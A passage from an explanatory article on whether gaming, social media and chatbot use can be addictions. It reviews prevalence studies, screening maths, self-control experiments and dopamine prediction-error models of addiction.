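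Governments have also limited play directly. South Korea's "shutdown" law blocked children from playing online between midnight and 6 a.m. Van Rooij and colleagues cite research that found the law had a negligible benefit and some negative outcomes.

China went further in 2019, restricting under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on most days and three hours on public holidays. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than seven billion hours of play from before and after the change and found no credible evidence that heavy play became less common. Their records didn't identify which players were minors, so the adult data could have hidden a fall among children. The data also predate the much tighter limits that China introduced in 2021.

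We can't learn much about addiction from either law. Children might evade a limit because they can't stop playing, or because they want to play and have a parent's login. The Chinese result is more useful as a warning to regulators that announcing a time limit doesn't guarantee it will work.

The two camps have different interests as well as different arguments. Rumpf and colleagues observe that many critics come from media psychology, game research and communication science, while supporters come mostly from psychiatry and public health. Within the American Psychological Association, the division for addiction psychology welcomed the diagnosis, according to *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*, while members of the division for media psychology opposed it. Rumpf and colleagues also warn that the games industry could use the critics' arguments as the tobacco industry once used doubts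 about smoking. However, the critics declared no industry funding, while most of Rumpf's co-authors belonged to the WHO advisory group on gaming disorder and some of them treat the condition. A reader can reasonably discount both sides a little and look at the data.

### How many gamers have the disorder?

Early studies put the prevalence of game addiction anywhere from 0.2% to 46%, as Przybylski and colleagues note. At least part of this variation comes from the studies' methods. They used different questionnaires and thresholds, and many recruited from gaming forums, which attract the most committed players, or from support groups, where people have already decided they have a problem.

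Przybylski, who had signed the first critical letter, tried to improve on this with his colleagues. They surveyed 18,932 people in four studies and registered analysis plans for three of them before collecting the data. About 2.4% of respondents reported five or more of the nine symptoms. When the researchers added one question and counted only people who also reported significant distress, the share fell to between 0.3% and 1.0%, depending on the survey.

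By comparison, an earlier British survey found gambling disorder in 1.0% of all adults and 2.6% of those aged 18 to 24. Przybylski and colleagues concluded that online games might be less addictive than gambling. But they calculated that even at a low rate, as many as one million American adults might meet the proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder.

Later estimates still vary. The American Psychiatric Association says 2–3% of people worldwide are affected, citing a 2021 meta-analysis. *Conceptualization and Measurement of Withdrawal Symptoms in Gaming Disorder* reports a range of 3% to 17%, depending on the region. Some of that variation may reflect real regional differences, but researchers still can't separate those from differences in measurement. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* reports that the field still lacks standard definitions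 and screening tools. Some respondents also exaggerate for fun. If 1% of teenagers tick every box as a joke, a condition that truly affects 1% will appear to affect about 2%.

Przybylski and colleagues found little sign that people who met the criteria were in worse health. Their average mental-health rating was 2.77, against 2.78 for everyone else. Critics often use this result to argue that the diagnosis picks out nothing of clinical importance. But only the fourth survey included the health questions, and just 0.3% of its 5,777 respondents, about 18 people, met the criteria. With so few people, the comparison could easily miss a substantial difference in mental health, such as half a standard deviation. The result gives some reason to doubt the diagnosis, but it does not prove that the condition is harmless.

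### Why rare conditions are easy to overcount

Even a good questionnaire can mislead researchers when a condition is rare. Suppose 1% of people have gaming disorder, and a questionnaire flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 10,000 people, it would flag 90 of the 100 who have the disorder and 495 of the 9,900 who don't, so about 85% of the people it flagged wouldn't have the disorder.

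- Of the 100 people with the disorder, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 people without it, it flags 5%, or 495.

The questionnaire flags 585 people, and only 90 of them, about 15%, have the disorder. A newspaper that reported the share flagged would say that 5.9% of people were addicted, nearly six times the true figure. The general formula is:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

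Even if nobody had the disorder, the questionnaire would flag 5% of the population. Most of the errors are false positives, because most of the people tested are healthy. With a specificity of 99%, the questionnaire would flag 189 people, and about 48% of them would have the disorder.

The same questionnaire works much better in a clinic. If 1,000 people come for help and 400 of them have the disorder, it flags 360 of the 400 and 30 of the other 600, so about 92% of the people flagged have the disorder. A psychiatrist who finds the questionnaire reliable for patients and a survey researcher who finds that it mostly flags enthusiasts can therefore both be right.

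These percentages are invented, and the real ones are hard to establish. To measure specificity, researchers need an independent way to tell who has the disorder. Doctors can check a rapid test for an infection against a laboratory culture. For gaming disorder, the best check is a clinical interview, but interviewers usually use the same disputed criteria.

### Whether cases last

Problem gaming is easier to regard as a disorder if it lasts more than a few months. Musetti and colleagues describe a study by Hong and colleagues that followed diagnosed gamers for a year. By the end, the diagnosis had changed for 60.4% of them. The overall number of cases stayed about the same, which implies that other people had developed the condition in the meantime. Repeated surveys that didn't track individuals would have found a stable rate, which could be misread as the same people remaining addicted.

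The least stable criteria were loss of interest in other activities, which changed in 60.7% of cases, and loss of control, which changed in 55.7%. Loss of control is central to the idea of compulsive use, so its instability is some evidence against the view that the condition is chronic.

The finding has less dramatic explanations. Hong and colleagues noted that many of their participants had mild cases, which tend to vary more. Someone who barely crosses a threshold one year may drop just below it the next without having changed much. Recovery also doesn't disprove an illness, since many people recover from depression. The finding does count against treating a single high score as evidence of a lasting addiction. It also means that a treatment study without a control group will look successful even if the treatment does nothing.

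### From games to chatbots

No official manual lists chatbot addiction as a diagnosis, but researchers have already begun to build scales for it. For example, *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire designed for Chinese college students.

In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), Dagnino, Fante and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, 3 from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. Nearly all the studies relied on surveys, most collected data only once, and 20 used college or university students. The terminology was even less consistent than it had been for gaming. One 2025 paper called AI dependency a recognized form of behavioral addiction, while another from the same year held that dependence generally doesn't reach the severity of addiction. A third paper, on "problematic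 use", was about plagiarism and cheating.

Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies into three groups: those that treat problematic use as a behavioral addiction or compulsive use, those on people who rely on AI for tasks they used to do themselves, and those on emotional attachment. These can occur together or separately. A student who can no longer write an essay without a chatbot has lost a useful skill, and the review found converging evidence that this kind of loss happens, but he may have no urge to open the chatbot once the essay is done. Someone else may love a companion chatbot and still stop using it at ten every night.

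Borrowed criteria are probably a bigger problem for chatbots than for games, because people also use chatbots to work. Nadia, a hypothetical translator, spends six hours a day with one. She uses it more than she did last year, gets irritable when the service goes down and thinks about better prompts on the train home. If a scale simply replaced "gaming" with "chatbot" in the DSM-5 criteria, she could meet those for tolerance, withdrawal and preoccupation, even though her employer would consider her productive. Questions about failed attempts to stop, and about damage to the rest of her life, would distinguish her from Tomasz, the hypothetical user who keeps reinstalling his companion app and has had a warning at work.

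In *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux reject the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". According to Bursa's *Study: AI chatbots are not addictive* (2025), they found no solid scientific evidence of a clinical addiction to such tools. In particular, they saw too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or impairment. The review of 12 studies that Dolan described reached a similar conclusion in 2026.

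Not all critics of the AI addiction label opposed gaming disorder. Joël Billieux, who wrote the "AIholic" paper with two others, also signed the defense of gaming disorder by Rumpf and colleagues. His position is consistent, because the evidence can be good enough for one diagnosis and not for the other. WHO held annual expert meetings from 2014 and could draw on case series and on clinics that already treated gamers, while research on chatbots has mostly produced questionnaires.

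Whether people call themselves addicted is not a reliable basis for diagnosing addiction. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) surveyed 380 American Instagram users. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only about 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In a further experiment, users prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less control over it. The symptom scale might be too strict, which would partly explain the gap. But if the researchers are right, many people mistake a habit for an addiction, and warnings about addictive apps could make the habit harder to change.

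Not all clinicians share this caution. Bradley Zicherman, who directs a youth recovery clinic at Stanford, told Scientific American that it is now appropriate to speak of social media addiction as a condition. Dongwook Yoon, senior author of the Reddit study by Shen and colleagues, complains about the response to chatbot addiction in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), saying that "some researchers deny it's even a real issue". Some users in the Reddit study described damage to their work, studies or relationships, the kind of consequence critics say is missing.

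Defenders of the new scales have a better argument than the Reddit posts. Researchers can't meet the critics' demand without some kind of measurement, because they can't find out whether compulsive chatbot use impairs people until they can identify it. An imperfect scale is a place to start, and using one doesn't commit anybody to a diagnosis. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026) reviews the proposed scales and mechanisms without presenting the condition as an established disorder. Vasiliu thinks emotional attachment and instant reinforcement may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people. That is compatible with Montag and Becker's argument, in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* (2026), that mental illness arises from many interacting causes and that researchers shouldn't look for a single one in the software.

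A scale that badly overstates prevalence can also be good enough for an experiment. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a chatbot, and after a year 1% of users of the first version and 2% of users of the second have a real problem. The questionnaire with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 5.85% of the first group and 6.7% of the second. Both figures are far too high, but they differ by 0.85 percentage points, close to the true difference of one point, because the rate of false alarms is nearly the same in both groups. The researchers would need a great many participants to distinguish that difference from chance. The questions would also have to ask about lost control and harm, because otherwise a version that people merely enjoyed more could raise the scores too.

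## The case that the problem is self-control, not disease

Someone who means to watch videos for ten minutes and watches for fifty has a problem, but it may not be a medical one. Economists call this gap between intended and actual use a self-control problem. People have the same trouble with exercise and saving for retirement, and few psychiatrists would diagnose them for it. If this view is right, an app could waste a lot of time for many people even if hardly any of them met the criteria for a disorder.

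### A model with two selves

In 2022, Kleinberg and colleagues modeled this conflict mathematically by splitting a user scrolling through a feed into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and wants to leave once it has seen enough. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue.

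The model has four quantities:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time. The paper mostly sets it to 1.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item pulls the impulsive self on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after food that makes you want another bite.

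A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once that interest runs out, the impulsive self may carry on for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

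If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose the reflective self would always stop after one item, so q = 0. The session length then simplifies to 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.5, the user sees two items on average, and if the company raises p to 0.8, the user sees five. The three extra items add no value, so if v is 6 and W is 1, the net value of the visit falls from 4 to 1.

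The company could also have reached five items by making the feed more interesting. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises from 0 to 0.75, the session again grows from two items to five, but now the net value rises from 4 to 19.

| Version of the feed | p | q | Expected items | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stronger pull | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| More lasting interest | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 19 |

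A company that sees only session length can't tell the last two rows apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy and treats longer sessions as a sign that they are. Even such a company can make its users worse off, so replacing advertising with subscriptions, or hiring kinder executives, might not be enough to prevent this.

If the company keeps raising p in the example, sessions grow to six items, at which point a visit is worth nothing to the user. Engagement would keep rising until p passed that point and the user went "cold turkey", as the paper puts it. This prediction assumes the reflective self correctly foresees what the impulsive self will do. Someone who underestimated p would keep coming back.

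Longer sessions can also be bad for users without any loss of self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a video on how to pair earphones with a phone. Poor videos keep that person watching longer than one good video would. Similarly, a chatbot that takes five messages to answer a simple question would record more engagement than one that takes one.

Generation adds to the items a company can show, so the highest engagement it can reach should rise or stay the same. The model doesn't predict that generated content will be worse than selected content. Users lose if the easiest way to hold them is to raise p, and gain if it is to raise v or q.

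The format probably matters too. The economist Renjie Bao argues in *Just One More Clip* (2026) that short videos worsen self-control because each one requires so little commitment. A chatbot's replies are also short, but the user usually has to write something before the next one arrives. In an extension of their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts the impulsive self. Typing a message might do the same, which would make a chatbot easier to leave than a feed that plays the next clip automatically.

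### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) ran a randomized experiment on American adults to measure the gap in practice. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020 and had them install an app that recorded screen time on their Android phones. The main analysis covers 1,933 people. Their combined use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. They call this social media use, although browsers made up 44 of those minutes.

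The experiment had two treatments, each assigned at random and independently of the other. The first offered people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. People with the offer used the apps 56 minutes a day less than people without it, a 39% reduction. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this persistence as evidence of habit formation, meaning that using an app now makes people want to use it more later.

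In the second treatment, people could set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day. Although they got no reward for doing so, 89% at some point set a limit tight enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

Economists call such a limit a commitment device. A person who expects to make good decisions in the moment has no reason to want fewer options later, so wanting one suggests that the person expects a self-control problem. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, although about 42% wouldn't give up anything. Participants seem to have foreseen most of their overuse but not all of it. Those in the control group underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded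 them of their recent use.

People gave up more than a third of their use in return for payments of $2.50 an hour, so they can't have valued that time very highly. That is hard to reconcile with a drug-like craving in most of them, though it doesn't rule out a craving in a few.

In the policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026), the same three economists conclude that many people are addicted to social media. But they define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, which doesn't require the impairment a clinician would look for. Of the five hypothetical users, Joan and Tomasz would both count, and so might someone who watches for just half an hour longer than planned. Ruth wouldn't, because her three hours are what she would choose.

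### Where the 31% comes from

The experiment's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Nobody observed a fall of 31%. Allcott and colleagues calculated it from the two treatments in three steps:

1. In the first three weeks with limits, use fell by about 24 minutes a day. The economists assume that the limits removed all temptation, so they treat 24 minutes as its immediate effect.
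2. The payments reveal the strength of the habit. The 19-minute reduction after they ended was about 34% of the 56-minute reduction before, so an extra minute of daily use in one three-week period adds about 0.34 minutes in the next. The later fall from 19 minutes to 12 implies further effects of 0.10 minutes, then 0.03 and so on. For someone whose use is steady, these add up to about 0.49.
3. A lasting cut therefore reinforces itself, because less use weakens the habit, which reduces use again. The total long-run effect is 24/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

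So about half of the 31% comes from the limits and the rest from the calculation about habits. That calculation assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, that habits fade by a constant fraction each period, and that they weaken in the same way whether people cut down because of a payment or a limit.

The results give some reason to doubt this last assumption. If it were true, the published estimates imply that the effect of the limits would have grown as people's habits weakened, from 24 minutes a day to about 41 by the last three weeks. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to prices and to self-control tools. Until researchers know which explanation is right, the 31% remains a projection,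 unlike the measured 16%.

If the limits removed only part of the temptation, self-control problems account for more than 31%. Most of the paper's alternative calculations give larger figures, as does weighting the sample to look more like the US population. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and the economists expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. About half of the time the limits removed also moved to other phone apps, so total screen time fell by less than the headline figure.

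The 31% is a share of minutes, so it doesn't directly measure how many people have a problem. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The average cost of the overuse was modest. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a charge of $1.09 an hour would have brought people's use down to what they would choose in advance. On that basis, temptation cost each person about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 people would give up for the limits. The estimate leaves out long-term effects, such as greater peace of mind or lost contact with friends. It also reflects the view that people can overuse a product and still be glad it exists.

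### When people wish a product did not exist

Some TikTok and Instagram users aren't glad that the platforms exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. The students then considered an offer in which all participating students at their university would leave the platform together. The average TikTok user would pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6.

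At those prices, 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have been better off if the platform had disappeared from their campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each student uses the app because the others do, and being the only one without it would be worse than using it. They found no such trap for map apps, which most students wanted to keep, so a general dislike of technology probably doesn't explain the result.

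This kind of trap is different from compulsion. A student might spend ten minutes on Instagram after lunch because her rowing club announces its plans there. She would choose the same ten minutes in advance, and she stops when she means to. A time limit wouldn't help her, because she needs the club to announce its plans somewhere else. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a trap can arise among fully rational people with perfect self-control.

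The two problems can also occur together. Users who preferred a world without the platform most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for still using it (40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram). But 33% of the TikTok group mentioned addiction or a lack of self-control, compared with 11% of the Instagram group. This may be because TikTok relies less on friends and more on a stream of videos from strangers.

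The exact dollar amounts deserve some caution. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused the Instagram version were less likely to want the platform gone. The joint departure also never took place, because the researchers didn't recruit the required two thirds of students at any university, although students in the Instagram study put the chance at 45% on average. The basic finding is more secure, because users' answers to a direct question about living without the platform were consistent with the prices they gave.

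A companion chatbot seems less likely to create a trap of this kind, since a private conversation doesn't exclude anybody, but AI used for school or work might create one. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues report an experiment with about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Parents would pay much more for a teenager's AI subscription when they believed that more other teenagers had one. Usage of a company's chatbot could rise for this reason even if no teenager found it hard to stop using.

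### Do these measures miss the worst cases?

Clinicians might object that an average person's lost half hour has little to do with the people they treat. The phone experiment's design gives some support to this objection. Allcott and colleagues excluded anyone who already used an app to limit their phone use, about 5% of those who completed the first survey. Some of those excluded may have been the people struggling most. Participants also had to keep answering surveys for months, which someone in crisis might not do.

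The two-selves model has a similar gap. In the model, the reflective self always decides whether to open the app, so a user who quits because visits have become worthless stays away until the content changes. Tomasz doesn't fit, because he deletes his chatbot as an improvised commitment device and then keeps reinstalling it. Shen and colleagues, whose Reddit study included people like him, warn against both treating everyday behavior as an illness and leaving real problems undiagnosed.

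Measuring demand for limits can also miss people who don't know they have a problem. Someone who wrongly expects to stop at midnight has no reason to pay for help. Allcott and colleagues think this may be especially common among adolescents, who may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. We could therefore learn little from low demand for limits among 14-year-olds, though they are the users regulators worry about most.

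But the economists' evidence also covers more serious cases. Before the treatments, 41% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one sign of what the researchers class as more severe addiction, such as trying and failing to cut down or losing sleep. The payments and limits improved an overall index of survey outcomes two to three times as much for people who scored above the median on the addiction measures as for those below it. This suggests self-control tools can help people who report more trouble. We can't tell from this whether they would be enough for someone like Joan, because the top half of an ordinary sample contains few people as badly affected as she is.

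### Which self should count?

Skeptics of the whole approach can object, conversely, that it finds too many problems. A man who watches comedy clips until one in the morning may regret it when the alarm goes off, because the pleasure is over and only the tiredness is left. He may also say he regrets it because people are supposed to disapprove of screen time. His regret is real, but it doesn't prove that the evening was a mistake.

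Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's actual preferences are those of the reflective self, but a philosopher could reasonably ask why the self who makes plans should outrank the self who enjoys the clips. They also warn companies against simply minimizing regretted use, because a user who never opens the app has nothing to regret. If better videos are also harder to stop watching, the best feed for a user may include some use they regret.

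The phone experiment partly avoids the problem by measuring what people choose beforehand, with money at stake, instead of how they feel afterward. But plans can be mistaken too. The limits participants set would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use if they had kept to them. Use actually fell by 22 minutes, mainly because people "snoozed" the limits to get more time. They may have given in to temptation, or they may have set limits that were too strict and sensibly changed their minds.

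Allcott and colleagues randomly varied the snooze function to help test whether people use it out of temptation or for a good reason. Some people could snooze immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and a final group couldn't snooze at all. Someone with a good reason to continue can wait two minutes, but a passing urge may fade in that time. If a short wait prevents most snoozing, temptation is the more likely explanation. They say they will report these comparisons in separate work.

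The size of the reduction can't settle the matter by itself. *SwitchTube* (2026), which presents a new self-control tool, notes that stricter tools generally cut screen time more. A lock that nobody could open would cut it most, even for people who were using their phones as they wished. Most participants kept their limits for weeks when they could have loosened them for the following day, which is better evidence of a lasting preference than the size of the reduction or one expression of regret on a questionnaire.

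The 2026 brief suggests applying the same idea to individual features. Autoplay, for example, might add ten minutes a day either because people enjoy the app more or because they find it harder to leave. It is engaging if people choosing in advance would keep it and allow themselves more time, and addictive in the economists' sense if they would switch it off or tighten their limits. Companies could run this test on generated clips. The economists call for more research on the distinction.

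### What is missing for chatbots

Nobody appears to have repeated either treatment with a companion chatbot or a feed of generated videos. No one has published an estimate, comparable to the 16%, of how much chatbot users would cut down if they could set their own limits.

The closest experiment tested for habit formation by asking people to start using a chatbot rather than stop. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people a daily task, either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had used the chatbot again. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 (62%) had gone back to the games.

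This is useful evidence against the idea that a companion chatbot causes compulsive use in anyone who tries it. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, because these participants were assigned to use it. Word games may also be unusually habit-forming, so a chatbot could be less so and some people could still stay up late using it.

In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) analyze a theoretical model in which AI gives people quick results but they learn less, so people tempted by those results can end up worse off. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate how much people would have to be paid to give up generative AI. More frequent users ask for more money. They may benefit more, but someone who can't stop might also demand a high price, and the question doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

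A chatbot version of the phone experiment might need to limit how often people open the chatbot rather than how long they use it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots with those who didn't. The dependent group used chatbots more often and reported a larger increase in use, but the length of their sessions didn't differ significantly. Someone who opens a chatbot forty times a day for a minute each could stay within a generous time limit and still feel unable to leave it alone.

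## What dopamine signals, and whether content can hijack it

People often explain compulsive scrolling by saying that engaging media floods the brain with dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to communicate. DW's *How TikTok-style videos keep human brains hooked on content* (2026) gives a typical version, in which intense rewards release a surge of this "pleasure" chemical, the brain protects itself by reducing its number of dopamine receptors, and ordinary pleasures become less enjoyable. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke told DW that people then need more videos "not to get high, but just to feel normal".

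Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) write in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* that digital media cause excessive dopamine spikes, that these spikes make receptors less sensitive, and that this turns voluntary use into compulsive use. Elsewhere they describe such mechanisms as plausible rather than definitive causal explanations. Their review covers 937 papers, but they searched only for papers about harm and did not assess the quality of individual studies. It is therefore weak evidence that digital media cause compulsive use in this way, though it is good evidence that many researchers believe they do.

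Some parts of the dopamine-flood story have better support than others. Playing a game seems to release dopamine. But most evidence is against the idea that dopamine produces pleasure, and there is very little evidence that video feeds wear out dopamine receptors.

### A signal of surprise

By the early 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues were recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the light instead and barely responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, firing dipped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

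This would be odd for a pleasure signal, since the monkeys presumably still enjoyed the juice. In 1997, Schultz and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the neurons were signaling a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Computer scientists were already using the same quantity to train machines.

In the simplest case, one cue comes before one reward. Let r be the size of the reward, V the value the learner expects, and a the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1:

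error = r − V

new V = V + a × error

Suppose r is 10, a is 0.5 and the learner starts by expecting nothing. The first error is 10, which raises V to 5. The second error is 5, which raises V to 7.5, and the third is 2.5. The error halves each time, so it soon nears zero even though the reward stays at 10.

The full rule also counts changes in expected future reward, which explains why the burst moves to the light. Without a discount for delay, the error at each moment is the reward received plus the change in V. For a trained monkey, an unexpected light raises V from 0 to 10, so the error at the light is 10. When the juice arrives, V falls back to 0, so the error is 10 − 10 = 0. If no juice comes, V still falls, and the error is 0 − 10 = −10. The real dips are much smaller than the bursts, so the formula fits imperfectly.

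On this theory, a clip that is exactly as funny as the viewer expected should produce no prediction error, and so no "hit" of dopamine, even if the viewer laughs.

### A drug that learning cannot cancel

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, used this theory in 2004 to explain how cocaine might take over learning. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected it. If the brain reads dopamine as "better than expected", every dose will seem better than expected, no matter how many came before. Redish represented the chemical surge with an extra term, D, and changed the rule so that the error can never fall below it:

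error = the larger of (r − V + D) and D

The table compares an ordinary reward with a drug for which D is 2. Both have r = 10 and a = 0.5.

| Exposure | Error, ordinary reward | V afterward | Error, drug | V afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 9.38 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 9.69 | 2 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 9.99 | 2 | 17.5 |

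From the fourth dose on, the drug's error stays at 2 and V rises by 1 with each dose. After ten doses, the learner values the drug at 17.5, although it still delivers a reward of 10. The learner will eventually choose the drug over a better natural reward, which is what Redish means by calling addiction irrational.

The model depends on taking the larger of the two values. If the error were simply r − V + D, V would rise to 12 and stop, and the drug would behave like a slightly larger ordinary reward. The model therefore assumes that learning can't cancel the surge, not just that drugs release a lot of dopamine.

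Some evidence supports the model. It implies that experienced users should show two dopamine responses, one to the cue and another to the drug itself. Redish cites an experiment on rats that had learned to associate a light and sound with cocaine, in which both the cue and the cocaine sharply raised their dopamine. The model also implies that drug users should respond less to price than people buying ordinary rewards do, and less still as they gain experience. In Redish's simulations, use fell about half as steeply for the drug as for natural rewards when the cost rose.

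Another prediction has less support. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts to come on with the tone. The rat usually learns little about the light, because it already expects the food and there is no error to learn from. Psychologists call this blocking. Redish predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine, because D guarantees an error every time. Leigh Panlilio and two colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking did occur, which suggests that the error doesn't persist as the model requires.

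The ever-rising value also fits poorly with the histories of many drug users. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. Redish's model allows for some of this, because a good enough alternative, such as a job or a family, can still outweigh the drug. But it also implies that stopping should get harder with each dose.

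Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value would really grow without limit. In a variant of the model, each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, so the values stayed finite, and the simulated behavior was similar. By 2008, Redish, Jensen and Johnson were treating addiction more broadly, as a failure of the decision-making system (*Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*).

### Can a video do what cocaine does?

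A clip reaches the brain through the eyes and ears and has no chemical route to the dopamine system. The viewer can therefore learn to expect whatever reward it brings, so D is zero. To keep the prediction errors going, a company would have to make the rewards unpredictable or keep improving them. The numbers below are invented to show what the rule implies.

Unpredictable rewards keep producing errors, but they don't make the viewer's estimate, V, grow without limit as it does in the drug example. Suppose each clip is worth either 0 or 20, with equal chances. If V is 10, each clip produces an error of +10 or −10, and these errors cancel on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, a good clip raises V from 10 to 11 and a bad one lowers it to 9. With a rate of 0.5, V swings more widely, but it still averages 10 and can't exceed 20.

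Suppose each clip is better than the last by an amount g. The error holds steady when V rises as fast as the reward, so a × error = g and the error settles at g/a. If g is 1 and a is 0.5, the error stays at 2 and V climbs by 1 with each clip, just as with the drug when D = 2.

The clips still differ from the drug in two ways. First, the error lasts only while the clips keep improving. If they level off, the error falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.5, and soon disappears. Second, V now stays below the reward instead of rising above it, so a viewer whose feed keeps improving undervalues the next clip slightly, while Redish's drug user overvalues the next dose by more and more.

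Improving content at anything like this rate would also be very hard. Suppose a feed learns a new user's tastes over 500 clips, and the value of a typical clip rises from 5 to 10. That would be an excellent result for the company, but g would be only 0.01 and the sustained error would be 0.02, less than half a percent of the value of any clip.

Generated media might be more rewarding than the best existing clips, or it might reach that level of reward sooner. Under this learning rule, either change would make the product more valuable to the user and produce a temporary run of positive prediction errors, but neither would make the user value the product above the reward it delivers. Khraishi and colleagues appealed to dopamine-driven feedback in their comparison with heroin, but the rule gives that comparison little support.

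The rule doesn't show that such media are harmless, though. Suppose another hour with a chatbot brings 10 units of benefit tonight and 15 units of harm from tiredness tomorrow. Someone who gives tomorrow half as much weight as tonight will compare 10 with 7.5 and keep chatting. Every expectation here is accurate and nothing has hijacked the dopamine system. But the person may still wish in the morning that they had stopped, which economists study as a self-control problem.

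### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge first published a different theory of addiction in 1993. They distinguish liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", a pull toward a reward, usually triggered by a cue. "Wanting" can occur without any conscious desire, and it can grow while liking stays the same. In their theory, dopamine drives "wanting" and has little to do with liking.

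Berridge and others got the idea from an experiment whose result they hadn't expected. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can gauge their reactions without requiring them to perform a task. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward on their own, but they still reacted with normal pleasure when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without making them appear to like it more.

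The same split appears in people. In one study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and insisted they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. In another study, people who developed an alcohol disorder over ten years reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

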